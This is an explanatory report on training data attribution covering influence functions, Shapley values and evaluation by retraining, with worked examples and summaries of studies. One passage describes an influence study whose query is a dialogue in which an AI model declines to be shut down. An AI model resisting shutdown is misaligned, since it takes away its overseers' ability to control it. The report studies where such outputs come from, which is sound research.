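# What influence functions, Shapley values and first-order training-dynamics scores measure about training data

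## What attribution to training data asks

Training data attribution scores training examples by their effect on a chosen behaviour of a trained model, which may be anything from a fitted line to a language model with billions of parameters. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled examples, put a value on data and choose what to train on. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), traces the idea to early work on linear regression, where statisticians wanted to know how much a single outlier could change a fitted line.

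Three families of score recur in this literature. Influence functions estimate the effect of slightly reweighting an example. Shapley values average an example's contribution over many possible training sets. First-order training-dynamics scores credit an example with the changes in loss from the updates that used it. Each family gives one number for how much an example mattered, but "mattered" has several exact definitions, and the same example can score positive under one and negative under another.

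### Training, loss and validation

A training set is a list of examples. A model's parameters, usually written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function measures how badly the model does on one example with its current parameters, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training set small.

The usual search method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and a short move in the opposite direction therefore lowers it. At each step the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, adds up their gradients and moves the parameters against the sum:

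θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) × (sum of the gradients of the examples in batch t)

The factor η(t), the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

A model can reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so developers also measure its validation loss, which is its loss on held-out data not used in training. Validation loss is the behaviour to explain below, though other behaviours are possible, such as the raw score a classifier gives to one answer.

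### A model with three training examples

Suppose a model estimates a single number θ, with loss ½(θ − z)² on an example z. The gradient is θ − z, and the value of θ with the lowest average loss is the mean of the training examples. The training set is A = 0, B = 0 and C = 3, and the validation point is 2. With no training data, the model keeps θ = 0, which gives a validation loss of 2.

A utility function is a rule that gives every subset of the training data a number, usually the performance of a model trained on it. Here the utility of a subset is the fall in validation loss from 2. Three examples make eight subsets:

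| Training set | θ | Validation loss | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A, B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A, C | 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.875 |
| B, C | 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.875 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

C alone overshoots the validation point. One zero next to it pulls the estimate down to 1.5, close to the target, and a second zero pulls it too far. (The figures for this example are plain arithmetic and come from no paper.)

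### Several questions in one

The most direct question is what would have happened without the example. The leave-one-out effect is the change in validation loss when one example is absent and the model trains again from the start:

leave-one-out effect of i = (validation loss after training without i) − (validation loss after training on everything)

For C this is 2 − 0.5 = +1.5. For A and B, which are identical, it is 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375.

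Throughout this report, a positive score means that the example helped by lowering validation loss. Papers differ in the order of subtraction. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the order above. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite order, so an example that lowers a loss gets a negative score. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses one order for the ordinary leave-one-out effect and the opposite order for its own variant. Two tables can therefore seem to contradict each other when only the sign differs.

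Leave-one-out needs no assumptions about the kind of model, but it requires n + 1 trainings for a training set of n examples. It also measures the effect of removing only one example at a time. In the small example, A and B each do harm of 0.375, but removing both leaves C alone with a utility of 1.5, the same as the full set, so the pair together does no harm. With real data, the sum of the separate effects often understates the joint effect instead. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite work in which related examples have a joint effect much larger than that sum.

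Instead of removing an example, one can reduce its data weight, which is the multiplier on its loss in the training objective. A weight of 1 is normal, and a weight of 0 removes the example. If the weight of C drops from 1 to 0.9, the estimate moves from 1 to about 0.931 and the validation loss rises by about 0.071. At that rate, lowering the weight to 0 would raise the loss by 0.71, less than half of the 1.5 increase that removal causes. The increases of 0.071 and 1.5 are both computed exactly, apart from rounding. The effect of a slight reweighting is a different quantity from the effect of removal because the loss does not change at a constant rate as the weight goes from 1 to 0.

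The effect of adding A also depends on what else is in the training set. In the table, adding A to the empty set or to B leaves utility unchanged, adding it to C raises utility by 0.375, and adding it to B and C together lowers utility by 0.375. Leave-one-out uses only the last case, which is reasonable for someone who has the full training set and wants to clean it. This choice is less obviously reasonable for someone who wants to price A before knowing what other data will be used with it, and an average over smaller sets may suit that purpose better.

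Finally, we can consider a single step of one training run. Suppose SGD visits one example at a time with a learning rate of 0.1. When θ is 0, the gradient on A is 0 and the step leaves θ unchanged. When θ is 1, the gradient is 1 and the same example moves the estimate back to 0.9, away from the validation point. The effect of an update depends on when it happens, which matters for large language models because they often see each example just once. Wang and colleagues therefore study a trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. They drop the example from one step, replay the rest of the run with the same starting parameters and sequence of batches, and compare the final losses. They point out that an influence function uses only the finished model, so it gives two copies of an example the same score wherever they appeared in the run.

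In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from differences in what the methods estimate, although people often attribute it to approximation error. They hold that a score is defined only once three things are fixed: the model behaviour, the intervention on the training example, and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model. To separate differences in these choices from approximation error, they trained a regularised logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single best solution, on small pictures of clothing. This let them compute the effects of interventions accurately while changing one choice at a time.

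The ranking of the training examples also depended on whether they were removed or upweighted, and on whether the measurement used the classifier's loss or its raw score for an answer. The largest difference came from the training process. The ranking from a single gradient step had almost no correlation with the ranking from an infinitesimal reweighting followed by full re-optimisation. The classifier was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a modern network. This strengthens the result, because complications in training can't explain the difference.

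In neural networks, confusion about which quantity is being estimated has also affected the reputation of whole methods. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions often predict leave-one-out retraining poorly in these networks but closely match a different quantity, roughly the effect of removing an example while holding the model's predictions near their present values. Whether that counts as failure depends on which quantity the user wanted. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) takes from this work the general rule that one should define the target separately from the approximation.

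Deleting a document, doubling its weight and replacing the whole data mixture are different changes. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that an estimate of the effect of one does not justify making another. They also caution that a document that helped a model form an ability may add little once the model has that ability, so a high score for past contribution is weak grounds for training the model on more documents like it.

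### One trained model, or a learning algorithm

The three-example model always ends up at the mean, but a neural network's result also depends on chance, because its training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order. The random seed is the number that fixes these choices in the software, so training on the same data with a different seed produces a different model.

A single leave-one-out comparison with two seeds therefore mixes the effect of the missing example with chance differences between the seeds. Repeating the comparison reduces this noise but requires many more trainings. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that measuring one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trainings, so halving σ quadruples the number. Measuring the effect of every example in a training set of size n takes n times as many.

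There are two ways to make the target definite. One is to average over seeds. The score then describes a learning algorithm, and says how a freshly trained model would differ, on average, if the example were absent. The other is to fix the seed and the order of the data, so that the score concerns one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, set out the difference with a standard decomposition. If f is the output after training on some version of the data and f̂ is the prediction of it, then, averaging over seeds,

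E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better attribution method can shrink the first term on the right, but no method that looks only at the data can reduce the second, which is the spread between seeds. If everything but the data is fixed, that spread is zero and perfect prediction is possible in principle. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that people often want to know about a specific model, and that averaging good single-model scores over many seeds would also give good scores for the algorithm.

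A score based on average predictions can also rank an example low even though removing it makes predictions vary far more between training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models and study how that distribution changes when an example is removed. In a small regression task with one input variable, the example whose removal changed the distribution most was not the one whose removal shifted the average prediction most. Its removal shifted the average only modestly but greatly increased the variation between runs.

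Access also limits the choice of what to measure. Someone who downloads a finished model usually cannot rerun its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that attribution should then measure the model's sensitivity to an example rather than the example's past contribution. Their reference procedure trains the finished model a little further on the full data, does the same without the example, and compares the two results. The comparison cancels the effect of the extra training itself, which can be large if the model had not converged. They then average over random orderings of the data. The result estimates how the model would respond to further training on the example, which may differ from how the example affected it during the original training.

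### Rank correlation and the linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reviews the common ways to evaluate attribution scores and finds a problem with each. Looking at the top-scoring examples by eye is subjective. Comparing scores with true leave-one-out effects or Shapley values often takes too much computation. Success at a side task, such as finding wrong labels, may depend on the details of that task. The paper proposes directly testing the scores' predictions about retraining, using the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

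The LDS relies on rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the size of the gaps. In Spearman's version one replaces each value by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1, while a value near 0 means that one order says little about the other. The procedure for the LDS is then as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
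2. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it. The sum is the predicted output.
3. Train a model on each subset and record the actual output, preferably averaged over several seeds.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs, and average it over the validation examples.

Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough. When the output is averaged over seeds, the LDS tests scores for a learning algorithm. Ilyas and Engstrom compute the same correlation with the seed and data order fixed, so it tests scores for a single model.

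The LDS can be perfect even when the predicted utilities are wrong. In the three-example model, with leave-one-out effects as scores and utility as the output, the scores for the subsets of size two sum to −0.75 for AB and 1.125 for both AC and BC. The true utilities are 0, 1.875 and 1.875. Every prediction is too low by 0.75, but the order is right, so the LDS is 1. The LDS also doesn't detect errors in ranking subsets of different sizes, because it compares only subsets of the same size. For example, the scores rank C alone (1.5) above AC (1.125), although AC has the higher true utility.

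Adding up scores assumes that examples do not interact. Most attribution methods make this assumption, explicitly or implicitly, and the LDS builds it into the prediction. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that very different utility functions can share the same individual scores, and hence the same LDS predictions. A high LDS is good evidence that the scores can rank training subsets of the tested size, but poor evidence that they describe how examples interact.

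A low LDS is ambiguous too, because some of the shortfall may be seed noise in the retrained models. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured λ, the ratio of the variance due to seeds to the variance due to the choice of subset. The median was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 0.39 for a language model on WikiText-2 (encyclopaedia text), and 0.19 for a model on QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question). With R seeds per subset, noise divides the Pearson correlation by √(1 + λ/R). With the usual five seeds, perfect attribution scores would reach only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, against about 0.98 on QNLI, so a raw correlation of 0.5 would indicate considerably better attribution on CIFAR-10 than on QNLI.

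## Influence functions: the effect of slightly reweighting one example

In the three-example model, lowering the weight of C from 1 to 0.9 raised the validation loss by 0.71 per unit of weight. Lowering it to 0.99 raises the loss by about 0.67 per unit, and the rate approaches 2/3 as the change shrinks. This limit is the influence of C. In general, an influence function is the derivative of a model quantity, here the validation loss, with respect to one example's data weight, computed at the trained optimum.

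Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trace influence functions to Jaeckel's 1972 memorandum on estimating standard errors and Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, the study of how far a few unusual data points can distort an estimate. In the 1970s, Cook and others also worked out the effect of deleting single observations from a regression. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) states that these deletion effects, suitably scaled, converge to influence functions as the sample grows. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method into modern machine learning. They note that most earlier work used small datasets, where exact solutions are practical. One 1980 study, for example, had 24 data points and 10 parameters.

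### The derivation

Let ℓ_i(θ) be the loss on training example i, w_i its data weight, and V(θ) the validation loss. Training minimises the weighted average loss

(1/n) × Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ)

and ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Write θ̂ for the parameters at the minimum. They depend on the weights, and the aim is to find how they move when a single weight, w_j, changes slightly.

Influence functions assume that training has converged to a unique minimum. If there were several minima, the parameters that training would reach under slightly different example weights would not be well defined.

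At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

(1/n) × Σ w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ̂) = 0

This holds for every choice of weights near 1. The left side therefore stays at zero while w_j changes, and its derivative with respect to w_j is zero too. The weight w_j affects the left side in two ways. It multiplies the gradient of example j, and it also moves θ̂, which changes the gradients of all the examples. Differentiation gives one term for each:

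(1/n) × ∇ℓ_j(θ̂) + H × dθ̂/dw_j = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. This step requires the loss to have second derivatives. When Koh and Liang applied the formula to a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, it greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. After they replaced the corner with a very tight curve, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.95 with those measured by retraining.

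The next step is to solve for the movement of the parameters, which requires an invertible Hessian. There must be no direction in which the training loss is completely flat. Then

dθ̂/dw_j = −(1/n) × H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_j(θ̂)

By the chain rule, the validation loss changes at the rate ∇V(θ̂) · dθ̂/dw_j. A helpful example lowers the validation loss as its weight rises, so the sign has to flip for helpful examples to score positive:

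influence score of j = (1/n) × ∇V(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_j(θ̂)

The result so far is exact. Using the score to predict the effect of removing an example assumes that the change is small, because the rate may vary as the weight falls to 0. With many examples, each weight is a small part of the objective, so the assumption is often reasonable. Koh and Liang tested it on a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. For the 500 images with the largest scores, the predicted and actual effects of removal matched closely.

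The training gradient is large when the model fits an example badly, which gives outliers and wrongly labeled examples a lot of influence. The validation gradient is the direction in which the validation loss rises fastest. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the other examples limit a change in the parameters. One example can move the parameters far only in directions where doing so would barely raise the loss on the rest of the data. When Koh and Liang left the inverse Hessian out of the influence calculation for a model that separates images of 1s from 7s, every training 7 seemed to help with a test 7. When they included it, many of the training 7s proved harmful.

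Koh and Liang also used the scores to debug a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will be readmitted to hospital. They altered the training data so that it included only four children, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. For a child that the model misclassified, the four training children had influence scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next largest score.

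### Scores in the three-example model

At θ̂ = 1 the gradients are 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for C, and the validation gradient is 1 − 2 = −1. Each loss has a second derivative of 1, so the Hessian is 1. The scores are:

- A and B: (1/3) × (−1) × 1 = −1/3 each
- C: (1/3) × (−1) × (−2) = +2/3

The three scores sum to zero, as influence scores do for any unregularised model at its optimum, because the training gradients sum to zero there and the scores are those gradients multiplied by the same fixed vector. Another way to see this is that doubling every example's weight leaves the minimum where it was, so raising all the weights equally doesn't change the model. An influence score therefore measures an example relative to the rest of the training set. Unless all the scores are zero, some will be negative however good the data is, so a negative score alone is weak evidence that an example is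 bad.

The zero-sum rule fails when training adds a separate penalty on large parameters, as in regularised regression, because the training gradients then balance the penalty's gradient instead of cancelling each other. The sum is zero again if each example's loss includes its share of the penalty, as in Koh and Liang's convention. The rule also may not hold for a network that stopped training early.

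The scores also understate the leave-one-out effects, which are +1.5 for C and −0.375 for A. Part of the difference comes from error in the predicted θ. The formula predicts that removing C moves θ from 1 to 1/3, but the true new value is 0. θ moves further than predicted because the formula uses the curvature of all three examples, while only two contribute curvature after C is removed.

Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for this. Their rescaled influence function recomputes the Hessian without the example and takes one Newton step, which is a jump to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss. For linear and logistic regression this amounts to multiplying the predicted movement of the parameters by

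1 / (1 − h_i)

where h_i is the leverage of example i, roughly the share of the total curvature that it supplies in its own direction. In the small example each leverage is 1/3 and the factor is 1.5. The predicted movement for C becomes −1 and the one for A becomes +0.5, both exactly right. What remains is the curvature of the validation loss, which a dot product with its gradient ignores:

| | A (or B) | C |
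|---|---|---|
| Influence score | −0.333 | 0.667 |
| Influence score, rescaled | −0.5 | 1 |
| Validation loss computed at the rescaled estimate of θ | −0.375 | 1.5 |
| True leave-one-out effect | −0.375 | 1.5 |

For A the plain score is closer than the rescaled one because its two errors partly cancel. For C they add up.

The effect of removing a group of examples is harder to predict. For A and B together, both methods add up the changes in θ predicted for removing each one alone. The plain formula gives 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1.67 and the rescaled version gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, but the true value is 3. Rescaling accounts for the curvature lost when each example is removed, but not for the larger effect of removing B once A is gone.

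Rubinstein and Hopkins compared influence functions with the rescaled estimates on five classification tasks covering images, text and sound. For each task they trained a logistic regression on features from a fixed network or on word counts, then removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect of the removal, while the rescaled estimates were close to the true values in almost every case. The gap between the methods was small when there were many more examples than parameters or when regularisation was strong, and it grew as those conditions weakened.

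Their work also explains why influence functions often rank examples well despite getting the sizes of the effects wrong. If all examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every estimate by about the same number, so the ranking stays the same, but it can change when leverages differ. In a task separating cats from dogs, influence functions misordered the removed groups, while the rescaled version remained accurate. This evidence all comes from logistic regression, and the method still needs an inverse Hessian, which is the main obstacle in large networks.

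### Computing the score in a neural network

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to form or invert in practice. Koh and Liang used the fact that you can multiply a Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without forming the matrix. Their procedure solves for the vector s = H⁻¹∇V once for each validation point. The score of any training example is then the dot product of s with that example's gradient, divided by n.

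One way to find s is the conjugate gradient method, which treats the problem as minimising a quadratic function and improves its guess step by step. Another, LiSSA, starts from v = ∇V and repeats the update

new estimate = v + (I − H) × old estimate

where I is the identity matrix, using a few random training examples at each step in place of the full Hessian. If H were the single number 0.5 and v were 1, the estimates would be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards the right answer of 2. The method converges slowly in directions of low curvature, and stopping early leaves an error.

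Influence functions have a more basic problem than cost. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that modern networks have many optima, and that training usually stops at a point that is not stationary. The Hessian there can have zero or negative curvature in some directions, which makes the formula undefined or meaningless. Practitioners make two changes to address this.

The first is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so that H becomes H + λI. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.001, and λ is 0.01. Damping reduces the factor by which the inverse multiplies the second direction from 1,000 to about 91, but reduces the factor for the first only from 1 to 0.99. This shrinks the part of each score that comes from flat directions, which can change the ranking of the examples. If λ is very large, the inverse is nearly a constant multiple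 of the identity, and the score is nearly proportional to the dot product of two gradients.

The second change replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix:

G = (1/n) × Σ J_iᵀ H_i J_i

J_i describes how the network's outputs on example i change with the parameters, and H_i is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. G leaves out the curvature of the network. Common losses such as squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the outputs (they never curve downwards), so G has no negative eigenvalues and G + λI is invertible for any λ > 0.

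Large language models need a further approximation. K-FAC, first devised to speed up training, ignores curvature that links different layers. *Brand New K-FACs* (2022) describes each layer's block of the curvature matrix as a Kronecker product, a large matrix built from every pairwise product of entries in two small ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two factors have two million between them. Inverting the two factors is enough to apply the inverse of the whole block.

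EK-FAC, the version used for influence functions, improves the fit. The eigenvectors of the two factors define a set of axes for the layer's parameters. K-FAC takes the curvature along each axis from the factors, while EK-FAC, introduced in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018), uses the average squared gradient measured along that axis. To apply the inverse, one rotates a gradient into these axes, divides each coordinate by the average for its axis plus the damping, and rotates back.

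TRAK takes another route and shrinks the gradients. Park and colleagues start from logistic regression, where a formula based on one Newton step already predicts removal well, and reduce a neural network to that case:

1. Near its trained parameters, approximate the network's raw output as a linear function of the parameters. The gradient of the output on an example then acts as that example's list of features.
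2. Multiply each gradient by the same random matrix, which compresses millions of numbers to k numbers, called φ.
3. Apply the logistic regression formula to the compressed features.
4. Average over a handful of trained models.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) writes out the resulting score. For one model, the score of training example i for a query z is

φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i × (1 − p_i)

where Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training examples and p_i is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on example i. The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian, and the last two factors together take the place of the training gradient. The full logistic regression formula also divides by 1 − h_i, the same correction that Rubinstein and Hopkins use. Park and colleagues dropped it because it did not improve predictions. The leverages of the compressed features sum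 to k, so the average leverage is k/n, and the correction is small when there are far more examples than compressed dimensions.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK in a statistical model with d parameters and finds that projection to k dimensions can shrink the scores of influential examples by a factor of about k/d. The scores of unrelated examples may shrink less, which can make the two groups hard to tell apart. A reliable ranking requires k to be well above d divided by the squared length of the true parameter vector, so k must be larger when the signal is weak, meaning that this vector is short.

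### Five gaps between the estimate and retraining

Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual effects even for a small convolutional network that had not converged. Later researchers often found poor agreement. Bae and colleagues separated the possible causes by starting from true leave-one-out retraining and changing one thing at a time until they reached the influence estimate:

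1. The warm-start gap. Influence functions describe the neighbourhood of the trained parameters, so the comparison should start retraining there instead of from scratch. With one minimum the two starts agree, but a network can end up somewhere else.
2. The proximity gap. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
3. The non-convergence gap. If the network had not finished training, retraining without an example also trains it for longer, and this extra training can swamp the effect of the missing example.
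4. The linearisation error. The estimate follows a straight line from the current weight, while the true response curves.
5. The solver error. LiSSA and similar methods solve for the inverse only approximately.

For each model they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured every step by the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data. Some of the results were:

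| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
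| Two-layer transformer, English text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The models have different kinds of output, so only comparisons within a row mean much. For every neural network here, the values in the first three columns are much larger than those in the last two. Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because they are differences between questions, and call only the last two "errors".

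The quantity left after the first three changes is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/n) × Σ D_i(θ, θˢ) − ε × ℓ_j(θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ is the trained network, finished or not, and ε = 1/n corresponds to removing example j. D_i is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output on example i has moved from the old one. For a loss L and outputs y and yˢ it is

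D = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ) · (y − yˢ)

For squared error of the form ½(y − t)², this is ½(y − yˢ)². The first term keeps the network's predictions near their current values, the second raises the loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the first and third terms are never negative and are zero at θˢ. When ε = 0, the trained network is therefore an exact optimum of this objective, as the derivation requires, even if it was far from an optimum of the original one.

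In the three-example model, with no damping, the PBRF for removing C is θ = 0, the same as retraining. The two match because the model is linear in its parameter and has converged. With damping of λ = 1, the PBRF would be 0.6, because the penalty keeps the estimate closer to its original value.

Influence estimates follow the PBRF much more closely than retraining. For the small network on clothing images, the rank correlation of the predicted changes in test loss was 0.00 with retraining from scratch, 0.07 with retraining from the trained parameters, and 0.92 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20 on digits, the figures were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. With only 20 removals per model, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.23 when there is no true relationship, so the retraining correlations are indistinguishable from zero. The gap between them and the PBRF correlations is too large to be sampling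 error. Differences in random seed don't fully explain it either, because the retraining from scratch reused the original starting parameters and, for the length of the original run, the same order of batches.

Three features of Koh and Liang's experiment help explain their correlation of 0.86. They retrained from the trained parameters, which removes the warm-start gap. They tested the 100 most influential examples, whose effects are larger than those of random examples and easier to distinguish from noise. Their network also had only 2,616 parameters.

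Bae and colleagues also continued training both with and without the example and took the difference, much as Wei and colleagues did in their reference procedure. For the clothing images, the Pearson correlation with influence estimates rose from 0.05 with ordinary warm-start retraining to 0.69, so much of the apparent failure there came from the extra training.

Bae and colleagues found tiny linearisation errors, but they mostly removed one example at a time and used damping. When they removed larger fractions of the data, the linearisation error rose sharply. Their results therefore need not conflict with those of Rubinstein and Hopkins, for whom linearisation was the main problem. Correlation also ignores any common scale, so estimates can correlate highly with the PBRF even if they are all too small.

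Good agreement between influence functions and the PBRF confirms that the linearisation and the solver work, though some agreement is expected because the PBRF's definition follows the approximations already in use. Bae and colleagues argue that the usual applications of influence functions don't depend on exact retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of a set of digit images and ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss. Checking the top 20% by PBRF score found over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions gave similar results. This is good evidence that influence functions are useful for data cleaning. For someone deciding whether to delete documents before training a new model, the near-zero correlations with retraining from scratch are more relevant.

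### Influence functions for language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) is still the largest demonstration among these studies. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic computed influence for language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, where the previous record was a 300-million-parameter image model. They used EK-FAC, which was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster. They still had to compute a gradient for every candidate training text, and they reduced this work by handling dozens of queries at once and by first filtering the texts for words shared with the query.

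One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant declined to be shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential training texts shared short strings of words with the dialogue but had little to do with its meaning. The top texts for the 52-billion-parameter model had few words in common with the dialogue but shared the theme of wanting to go on living. The highest-ranked was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Across queries, influence was spread over many texts, which counts against the idea that typical outputs come from memorising a handful of them. Influence fell to nearly zero when key phrases in a training text appeared in the reverse order.

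These findings describe the PBRF of a pretrained model. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF but did not test how well the PBRF captures training. They expect it to miss large reorganisations of a network during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They also analysed only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold part of each model's parameters. They searched only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some texts with more influence than those they found.

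*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) later tested one of these restrictions, the choice of layers, on a model with about 1.6 million parameters in its MLP and attention layers. Leaving out the attention layers lowered its accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper regards this loss as acceptable, but it is noticeable, and the model is tiny compared with those in use.

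Other teams have applied influence functions to openly available models, though not at 52 billion parameters. *Usable XAI* (2024) ran EK-FAC on models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) used random dropout to compress the gradients of models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but it scored only 2,000 training texts for the smaller model. The number of texts limits these methods as much as model size does, because each text needs its own gradient. *TiKMiX* (2025) argues that scoring single examples takes too much compute for large-scale pretraining, and computes one influence score for each domain of data.

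Studies from 2026 have mostly used smaller models that researchers can train themselves. *Under the Influence* (2026) trained GPT-2 models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to evaluate influence functions under controlled conditions. It chose behaviours that plausibly depend on particular training examples, and still found that interactions between examples played a considerable part. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studies how language models learn grammar, adopts the narrower reading that follows from Bae and colleagues' work. It treats a score as a measure of how the trained model's preferences respond when a sentence is given more weight, and makes no direct claim about retraining without that sentence. Comparisons with retraining are still much smaller in scale than the largest influence calculations. *STRIDE* (2026), which proposes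 a different kind of attribution method, used 256 subsets of pretraining data to test scores for models of up to 1.38 billion parameters.

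## Shapley values: average contribution over many possible training sets

The Shapley value of an example averages its contribution over every training set that the other examples could form, from the empty set to all of them. An influence score instead measures the effect of slightly changing the example's weight in the full training set.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide what they earn together. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) and *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) applied it to machine learning. The training examples are the players, and the utility function gives what each group earns. Ghorbani and Zou named the result Data Shapley. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes it as an increasingly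 standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare.

### The formula

The marginal contribution of example i to a set S is the change in utility when i joins it, U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S). Suppose the n training examples arrive one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of i is its average marginal contribution to the examples that came before it:

φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders [U(examples before i, plus i) − U(examples before i)]

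Many orders put the same set before i. Grouping them gives an equivalent formula:

φ_i = (1/n) × Σ over all sets S without i [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here |S| is the number of examples in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula averages the marginal contributions within each set size, then averages those results across sizes, giving each size equal weight.

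With three examples there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A, C, B | 0 | −0.375 | 1.875 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B, C, A | −0.375 | 0 | 1.875 |
| C, A, B | 0.375 | −0.375 | 1.5 |
| C, B, A | −0.375 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | 1.625 |

A's contribution changes sign because adding one zero to a training set that contains only C moves the estimate closer to the validation point, while adding a second moves it too far. A is harmful when it is added last, which happens in two of the six orders, and helpful in only one order, so its average contribution is slightly negative.

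### The four axioms

Shapley proved that only one scoring rule satisfies a particular set of four axioms for every utility function. Each axiom has consequences when the players are training examples.

Under the null player axiom, an example i has value φ_i = 0 if adding it never changes the utility, meaning that U(S ∪ {i}) = U(S) for every subset S without i. Very few real examples meet this condition because it covers every subset, including tiny ones. A copy of a useful example does not meet it, because the copy is useful when the subset lacks the original.

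The symmetry axiom requires φ_i = φ_j if U(S ∪ {i}) = U(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j. Identical examples such as A and B must therefore score the same, even if one was collected first.

Linearity means that φ_i(aU + bV) = aφ_i(U) + bφ_i(V) for any utilities U and V and numbers a and b. If the utility is a sum over validation points, as with total loss, an example's score is the sum of its scores for the individual points. Jia and colleagues add that when several applications use the same data, each can compute its scores separately. Scores for a utility such as the worst accuracy over several groups of patients can't be broken down this way.

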